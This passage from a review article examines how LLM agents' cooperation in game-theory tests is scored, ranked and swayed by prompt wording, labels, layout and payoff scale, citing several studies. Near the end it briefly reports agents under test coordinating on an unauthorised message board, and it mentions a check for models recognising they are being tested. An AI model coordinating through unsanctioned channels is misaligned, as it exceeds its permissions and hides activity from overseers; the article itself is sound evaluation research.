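A transcript from Haggling shows how much a judgement based on the text can differ from the payoff. Maeve, a merchant played by one of the submitted agents, is selling bruised apples. She tells her customer that she paid two coins apiece for them, offers them at one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter. A language model's summary of her behaviour praised her balance of assertiveness and flexibility and the "pragmatic agreement" she reached. If she paid two coins, she lost three quarters of a coin on every apple. But the figure may be false, either as a bargaining ploy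 or by mistake, and the experimenter can tell only if the program recorded what the apples cost her. In another game, a merchant named Ivy made no deal, yet the summary still credited her with strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent.

Smith and colleagues used these summaries to understand why some agents did better, but not to determine the rankings. They also used a language model's ratings of traits such as fairness and empathy to understand this. The ratings correlated with returns, but that could mean that cooperative agents earned more or that the model gave higher ratings to agents that had visibly succeeded.

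### What the scores showed

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the theoretical minimum in each scenario and 1 the maximum. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most.

The 0.426 score reflects rescaled returns, so it doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. In the four-round game above, a player's return can range from 0 to 16. Two players who always cooperate get 12 each, which rescales to 0.75, and two who always defect get 0.25. A player scores 1 only by defecting in every round while the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and would score 1. If the contest defined its maximum as the most a single player could earn, the same degree of cooperation would produce different scores in different games.

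The organisers also entered a baseline called the rational agent. In a statistical model that adjusted for scenario difficulty, only five submissions were significantly better than it. Most of the rest did about as well or significantly worse. Despite its name, the baseline didn't play optimally, and an optimal agent would have been much harder to beat. The result is still disappointing for the other 20 teams, whose extra code brought no clear improvement.

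### Ranking the agents

Because the settings varied at random, Smith and colleagues didn't think raw scores were comparable, so they based their main ranking on Elo ratings. The Elo system, which comes from chess, rates each player from wins and losses against other players. The top submission, MegaMind, had 1,588 points and the rational agent 1,477. On the usual Elo scale, this 111-point lead is modest and means MegaMind should beat the rational agent about 65% of the time.

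The researchers also applied methods from voting theory, treating each scenario's ranking of the agents like a ballot. Copeland's method compares every pair of agents and gives an agent one point for each rival it beats. MegaMind beat all 25 others. It also came first or tied for first under two other voting methods, and came second under an experimental method that kept individual runs separate instead of averaging them.

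The order below first place varied much more between ranking methods. An entry called taehun_cgcal came fourth by Elo, tied for second under Copeland's method, was eighth under another voting rule, and was 13th under the experimental method. According to the contest paper, the same three agents ranked highest under every method, but its tables support this only for the final.

In the final, the five best submissions and the rational agent played with one another. This time, taehun_cgcal won by every method the researchers applied. MegaMind came last by Elo, behind the rational agent, and fourth of six by the voting methods. The agents' designs may explain part of the reversal. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, which may have worked better against the organisers' bots than against other strong entries. The winner looked for common ground among the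 other players while also considering its own expected profit. But the final was small, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings can be sensitive to noise when agents are close. The reversal does show that a rating earned among one set of partners may not hold among another.

### Do the tags identify missing abilities?

To find out which abilities the agents lacked, Smith and colleagues fitted a regression that estimated how much each tag changed the expected score. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the contest tested cooperative skills, because agents did worse where they needed those skills more. The designers had assigned the tags before seeing any results, which supports this interpretation.

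However, five substrates are too few to separate eight abilities. In the published list, "persuasion" applies to every substrate except Haggling, so its effect is hard to tell apart from any other difference between Haggling and the other four. "Convention following" appears only in Reality Show, and "coordination" only in Pub Coordination. A low score in Reality Show could mean that agents were bad at following conventions, that Gemma 2 was bad at payoff matrices, or that no one who cooperated could reach the rescaled maximum.

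A second analysis estimated each agent's hidden abilities from the scenarios in which it did well. Skill at persuasion best distinguished the top agents from the rational agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The researchers kept only the tags that went with lower scores, which excluded any that would have contradicted the idea that tags mark difficult tasks. They also published profiles only for agents whose scores the method could predict reasonably well. For some of the others, none of the prediction methods did better than guessing the agent's average score.

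The designers could test whether persuasion is the obstacle by running the same strike twice, with the same wages and the same number of strikers needed. In one version, most workers would start out opposed and the agent would have to win them over. In the other, they would already be willing to strike. A difference in scores would then be much harder to attribute to the setting.

### Overfitting, a small model and 14 scenarios

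Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted their agents to details of the public scenarios. This is plausible, since teams made 878 submission attempts and many watched the public leaderboard closely. Overfitting would be a serious weakness because the evaluation scenarios were new versions of the same five problems, and an agent that fails when a familiar dilemma is set in a different town hasn't learned much about cooperation.

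But the partners also changed. The development scenarios contained cooperative background players, while the evaluation added some uncooperative ones and the best teams' agents. These new partners might have lowered scores even without overfitting. Running the final agents in the new settings with the old partners, and in the old settings with the new partners, would separate the two explanations.

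Gemma 2, the small model that every team had to use, sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Participants also reported that an agent's dialogue often didn't match what it then did. A worker who promised to strike but turned up for work may have lied, or Gemma may have lost track of the promise. The same model apparently also ran the game master, since the paper lists access to Gemma 2 as the only special requirement for repeating the experiments. If so, the contest shared the weakness that Lombardi and Lenci found, because it relied on a small model to keep track of what everyone knew and work out what followed. The results provide little evidence about how larger models would have done in either role.

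Repeating the 14 scenarios many times gives a precise average for those scenarios, with a standard error of only 0.005. That figure doesn't account for the uncertainty from using so few scenarios. Scores differ so much between scenarios that another 14 could easily have produced a different average, and perhaps a different winner.

### Whose idea of cooperation?

Smith and colleagues point out that when designers know beforehand what counts as cooperative behaviour, the formal score lets them avoid comparing one agent's welfare with another's. In Labor Collective Action, they can count the strikers without deciding whether a lost day's wages matter more to a worker with three children than to a single worker. Two laboratories that agree on who went on strike will also get the same score.

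The objection is that the designers must judge whose welfare matters before they can sort the strategies. According to the contest paper, a successful strike benefits everyone, but "everyone" means the workers. The boss is also a character in the simulation and pays the higher wages. Someone who counted the boss, or the customers who may pay more, could describe the strikers in the same terms as the two shops that agreed to keep their prices high. Good arguments for treating a strike differently from a price cartel, such as the boss's greater power over the workers, are about fairness, and designers who score cooperation by counting strikers assume those arguments are right.

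Returns also depend on the designer's judgment. The designer chooses how much a strike raises wages and how many workers it needs, and those numbers determine whether a worker gains by joining. If a reward model scores the outcome, its prompt and training add further judgments that are harder to inspect than a wage table.

Classifying strategies as cooperative or uncooperative in advance is easiest when agents have only two options. In free text, a worker might propose that everyone keep working while the boss opens the accounts to an elected committee and shares any profit above an agreed level. Suppose the boss accepts and everyone, including the boss, ends up better off than after a strike. If the score recognises only "strike" and "work" and treats striking as cooperation, it would count all the workers as working, and the worker's proposal would have reduced the measured cooperation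 rate to zero.

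## Do models behave differently when the same dilemma is put in another format?

The format of an experiment can affect what agents do as well as how experimenters score it. For example, a worker who can only answer "strike" or "work" cannot propose opening the accounts. A model that defects when a choice is presented as a table of payoffs may cooperate when the same choice comes up in a story.

Researchers can change the format by describing the situation differently or by changing how the model has to answer. They have mostly changed the description. In most of the studies below, the model still picks a move from a list or gives a number, so the results show how wording affects these restricted answers, but not what the model would do if it could write anything.

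### From a story to a table of payoffs

*GT-HarmBench* compares three descriptions of the same kinds of game. The researchers had GPT-5.1 turn risks from a catalogue of AI risks into stories about two players with two options each. They kept the 1,535 stories that GPT-5.1 rated as realistic and faithful to the intended game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story describes in words which outcomes each side prefers. A second version adds numerical payoffs, and a third drops the story and gives only the numbers.

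With the story alone, two copies of the same model cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, averaged over 15 models. The rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding the numbers made the models more self-interested on average. Across the 14 models tested both ways, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that maximised the total payoff fell by 10.6 points. These choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. They hardly changed for four others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and became more common for Grok 4.1 Fast.

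In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with no story, the models chose mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium, 91% of the time on average. They defected far less in the stories, so someone who had seen only one format would have been wrong about the other.

The story and the bare table may not pose the same dilemma. The numbers cover only the two players, but a model's choice to accept limits on autonomous weapons may also reflect the danger to civilians. If civilian deaths count against defecting for that model, the story may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma for it, and it could cooperate in the story and defect in the bare table without being inconsistent. Comparing the story with and without numbers is cleaner because both versions include the civilians. Adding the numbers had a real effect, but a much smaller one than replacing the story with the bare table.

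The order of the options can also influence the answer. In the benchmark's Coordination games, two players have to choose the same option without talking. The models did so 85% of the time when they saw the payoffs and the options in their usual order. Shuffling the order lowered the rate by 10.5 points, which suggests that some models had coordinated by picking whichever option came first, a strategy unavailable to an agent that writes its own action.

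### "Cooperate" and "Defect", or "Circle" and "Square"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested whether the names of the moves matter. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0. The prompt asked only for the name of a move. The researchers then disguised the game step by step and measured how often the first player cooperated:

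| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs doubled, plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost all the time until the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed, so the payoffs alone didn't produce their cooperation. The smallest model had mostly defected, but it began to cooperate once the prompt no longer named the game. Its results then varied widely between runs, so its average of 51% is a poor predictor of any single game.

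Near-total cooperation also depended on requiring an immediate answer. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the models reason step by step first, Llama 3 70B almost never cooperated, even with the original labels. If both copies of a model cooperated equally often, the published results imply cooperation rates of roughly 22% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 15% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The three larger models also stopped cooperating when they played against the 8B model, which defected, so they weren't simply repeating an attractive word regardless of what their opponent did.

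The models also often failed to play close to an equilibrium when the moves had neutral labels. In 48 randomly generated games with moves called "Circle" and "Square", Qwen 2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and Llama 3 70B in none. In the six games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. These games had different payoffs from the original game, so the new labels can't explain the whole drop from 100%.

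Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for a cause inside the models. They estimated which move a model would choose if it stopped after each layer of the network. With the original labels, the estimate for the 8B model shifted strongly towards cooperation in the late layers, but the final layer reversed it. This late shift was absent with the labels "Circle" and "Square". They could also make the model more or less likely to cooperate by adjusting one internal signal.

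The paper's results contradict its claim that the size of the final correction also matches how different models behave when they reason step by step. Llama 3 70B had the most cooperative internal estimate of the three models examined, yet it almost always defected when it reasoned first. The evidence that the words matter is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of the differences between models.

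### Personas, instructions and memory

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied how the prompt for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma presented the agent's character, the instructions and the history of play. They used the same payoffs as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos and ran each condition 30 times with GPT-5.2.

Researchers described the same character, a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two agents played each other, those given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph.

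The table had the largest effect when the opponent was a program that always cooperated. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Against this opponent, a player earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so agents cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table. Agents with the bulleted list earned 1.46 points less than agents with the table, which implies that they cooperated about 73% of the time. A researcher who used only one of these layouts would have reached a conclusion about GPT-5.2 that depended on which one they chose.

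The gap in cooperation between the most and least cooperative layouts was 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Testing a second model therefore isn't enough to rule out an effect of layout, because the second model may be one whose cooperation barely changes with the layout.

Instructions that described the game in moral terms led to more cooperation than standard game-theory wording or wording about risk. The format of the history mattered much less, and most changes to it moved the cooperation rate by less than 10 points. Ye and colleagues tested both only with the paragraph version of the character, so either effect might be larger or smaller with a different layout.

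They also ran a less structured simulation, in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a social network. Each agent still chose from four actions (post, repost, reply or do nothing), but it could write its own posts. Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how far back the agents could remember had no significant effect. These results don't show that open-ended simulations are more robust. The shifts are small next to 76 points, but they come from different changes and a different measure.

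### Larger numbers and other languages

The unit of a payoff scale is arbitrary, as explained earlier, so multiplying every payoff by ten shouldn't change what a consistent player does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this as a test. They ran 10,000 games of ten rounds each, in which two copies of a model played a Prisoner's Dilemma presented as a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties to minimise:

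| | Other player picks A | Other player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A (defect) | 6 | 0 |
| You pick B (cooperate) | 10 | 2 |

The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten different factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Every model's cooperation rate changed, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
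| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points, while Grok alone varied by 64. Their ranking also changed. At some scales Grok looked less cooperative than Claude did at any scale, and at others it looked more cooperative than Gemini did at any scale.

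Han and colleagues also gave each agent a one-line character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When all the penalties were 1 or less, every model cooperated more often if the prompt called it selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative character, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one. For Qwen, the difference was 91 points at the two smallest scales and 68 points at the others.

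The data don't show why this happened, but models may sometimes have treated penalties as rewards. If the numbers in the table were points to collect, B would be better than A whatever the other player did (10 against 6, or 2 against 0). A selfish agent that misread the table this way would choose B, and the researchers would record cooperation. Alternatively, the interrogation setting may have suggested a different meaning of "cooperative", since a cooperative suspect helps the police.

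The Arabic and Chinese prompts made the first mistake more likely because they called the numbers penalties but asked the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept these flaws because they were reusing existing prompts, and caution against treating differences between languages as cultural. The effect of payoff size within a single language is safer evidence, because the wording stays the same. That effect was largest in English for four of the five models, so poor translation can't explain the main result.

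### A contrast that survived a change of story

Some differences between models persist when the description changes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without this option. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to give to the group's project. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members. In a group of seven, giving a token therefore returned about 0.23 tokens to the giver and 1.37 to the other six combined.

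Four conventional models gave more on average than any of the models trained to reason at length. Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 18.7 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. In 69.3% of its decisions, o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a community project to test whether its technical wording explained the models' behavior. Contributions became investments, and the two groups became the "Independent Group" and the "Accountable Group". Llama still gave almost everything (18.8 tokens) and never free-rode. o1-mini's free-riding rate fell to 45.7%, so the gap between the two models narrowed but remained large.

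This result comes from a single run of each model with the new story, while the original figures average five runs. In other single runs, where the researchers changed the multiplier or the punishment rules instead and kept the usual 20 tokens, o1-mini free-rode in 66.7% to 90.5% of its decisions, compared with 45.7% here. The story therefore probably made o1-mini more generous. But the new prompt also said that success depended on how well the group collaborated and asked the agent to consider the community's success, so the extra generosity may have come from these hints.

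The researchers had also chosen two models that behaved very differently to begin with. A story that cuts free-riding by 24 points still leaves a clear difference between Llama and o1-mini, but it could easily reverse the order of two models that behaved more alike. Llama 3.3 70B may also be unusually steady, since it was among the models whose behavior hardly changed when *GT-HarmBench* added numbers to its stories.

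### One economy in two simulators

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) made a more ambitious comparison, changing the agents and the program as well as the wording. It modelled similar small economies with agents trained by reinforcement learning in the AI-Economist, a simulator for studying taxes, and with language agents in Concordia. In both, six agents traded wood, stone and iron, built three types of house, and could sell houses or building skills. Three agents started as experts and three as novices.

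The economy had three possible systems of government: each agent decided how to invest its own taxes, the agents voted and the government followed the result, or the government decided alone. With reinforcement learning, agents under the voting system built the most houses relative to the number they traded. In Concordia, when the game master had been told to promote equality, agents seemed to build the most if the government decided alone. When it had been told to promote productivity, they seemed to build the most if they directed their own taxes.

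The two sets of results may be compatible, because Dizaji reports ratios for one simulator and amounts for the other. Suppose agents build 10 houses and trade 5 under one system, and build 12 and trade 12 under another. The ratio of building to trading is higher under the first system (2 compared with 1), but agents build more houses under the second. A fair comparison would need the same measure for both simulators.

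Even with a common measure, the cause of a difference would be hard to find. The reinforcement-learning agents improved by trial and error over 5,000 steps, while the Concordia agents had no such training. The government was a trained planner in one simulator and a game master in the other. Dizaji ran only one simulation per setting and describes the work as exploratory. The study shows that researchers can build the same economy in both formats, but it measures how much agents build and trade, so it doesn't test whether cooperation carries over from one format to the other.

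### How to isolate free-text action

A model can reply in sentences and still be limited to a fixed set of actions. Han and colleagues accepted free-text replies, but a program then searched each reply for one of the two options. If it couldn't find one after three attempts, it recorded defection. This happened in at most 2% of decisions, but a model playing a prisoner who kept proposing a third course of action would have counted as a defector.

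Describing a conversation in a prompt is different from letting agents have one. *GT-HarmBench* tested communication by adding a description of an exchange of messages before the choice. In Chicken, this raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. Two agents that could write to each other might have made the same mistake, or might have agreed on who should swerve.

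Wyse and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of free text when they compared coded and free-text contracts on the same boards, but the players with coded contracts had also approved an explicit list of tiles. A cleaner experiment would give copies of one model the same description and randomly assign half to choose from a list and half to write what they do. Repeating this with a bare payoff table and with a story could show whether the effect of free text depends on the description.

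The hard part is comparing the answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 agents choose "cooperate" from the list and 60 choose "defect". (The numbers are invented.) In free text, 30 of another 100 clearly cooperate, 20 clearly defect and 50 propose something else. The cooperation rate in free text could then be any of the following:

| Treatment of the 50 other proposals | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as not cooperating | 30% |
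| Leave them out | 60% |
| Count them as cooperating | 80% |

The same answers could therefore show that free text reduces cooperation by 10 points or doubles it. The experimenter should choose the rule before seeing any answers and report the proposals separately. It would also help to show the 50 agents the original list afterwards and ask what they would do if those were the only options. If about 10 of them picked "cooperate", the total would be 40 out of 100, the same as with the list. Free text would then have given the agents more options without changing how they choose between the original two.

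The game master could also create a false difference between the formats by misreading free text. To prevent this, the experimenter can turn each listed choice into an ordinary sentence and send it through the same game master. Any errors it makes in reading plain statements of "cooperate" and "defect" would then affect both groups.

### The case for listed moves

The studies in this section are a good argument for listed moves, because they could detect the effects of wording only by keeping nearly everything else fixed. Han and colleagues recorded 200,000 decisions, scored them automatically and compared them with the exact prediction that changing the scale should have no effect. Such a precise prediction would be difficult to make about a free negotiation, where the agents might discuss different things after the first message.

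Ye and colleagues argue that simulations become harder to audit as they become more open-ended. A two-move game already has a persona, instructions, labels, payoffs and a history, any of which may affect the result. Concordia adds a game master, which has its own prompts and memories and writes much of what the agents read. If the layout of a single paragraph can change cooperation by 76 points, differences in how the game master narrates two runs might do the same. The experimenter can't hold that narration constant without making the simulation less open-ended.

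A result that can be repeated may not hold under other conditions. The three larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's original game cooperated in every round of every run. Another laboratory could expect the same result with the same prompt, but not if it renamed the moves. To claim that a model is cooperative, rather than that it cooperates in response to one prompt, researchers have to vary the labels, the layout, the payoffs and the story, which is at least easy when a program does the scoring.

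### The case for open text

People who use AI agents to negotiate or run a project will seldom give them a payoff matrix and two labelled moves. They will describe a situation and leave the agent to work out its options. Open-text tests are closer to this kind of use. They also avoid the navigation problems that can make an agent look like a defector in a grid world even when it is willing to cooperate.

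Realistic wording doesn't make a test realistic in every way. A language model wrote and selected the stories in *GT-HarmBench*. The researchers checked whether the models recognised that they were in a test and found signs of this in only 0.34% of the reasoning samples they examined. That is reassuring, but a model might suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

The stronger argument for open text is that agents may do something nobody expected. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents under test had coordinated the previous month on a message board nobody had authorised. If experimenters leave out an option because they haven't thought of it, an agent confined to their list can't reveal the omission.

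Once an unexpected action has appeared in open text, researchers can study it with listed moves. In the strike scenario, they could add "offer to keep working in return for a share of the profits" as a third option, work out its payoffs and test it in different wordings on many models. This would show how often models choose the offer when they see it, but only the open version can measure how often they think of it themselves.
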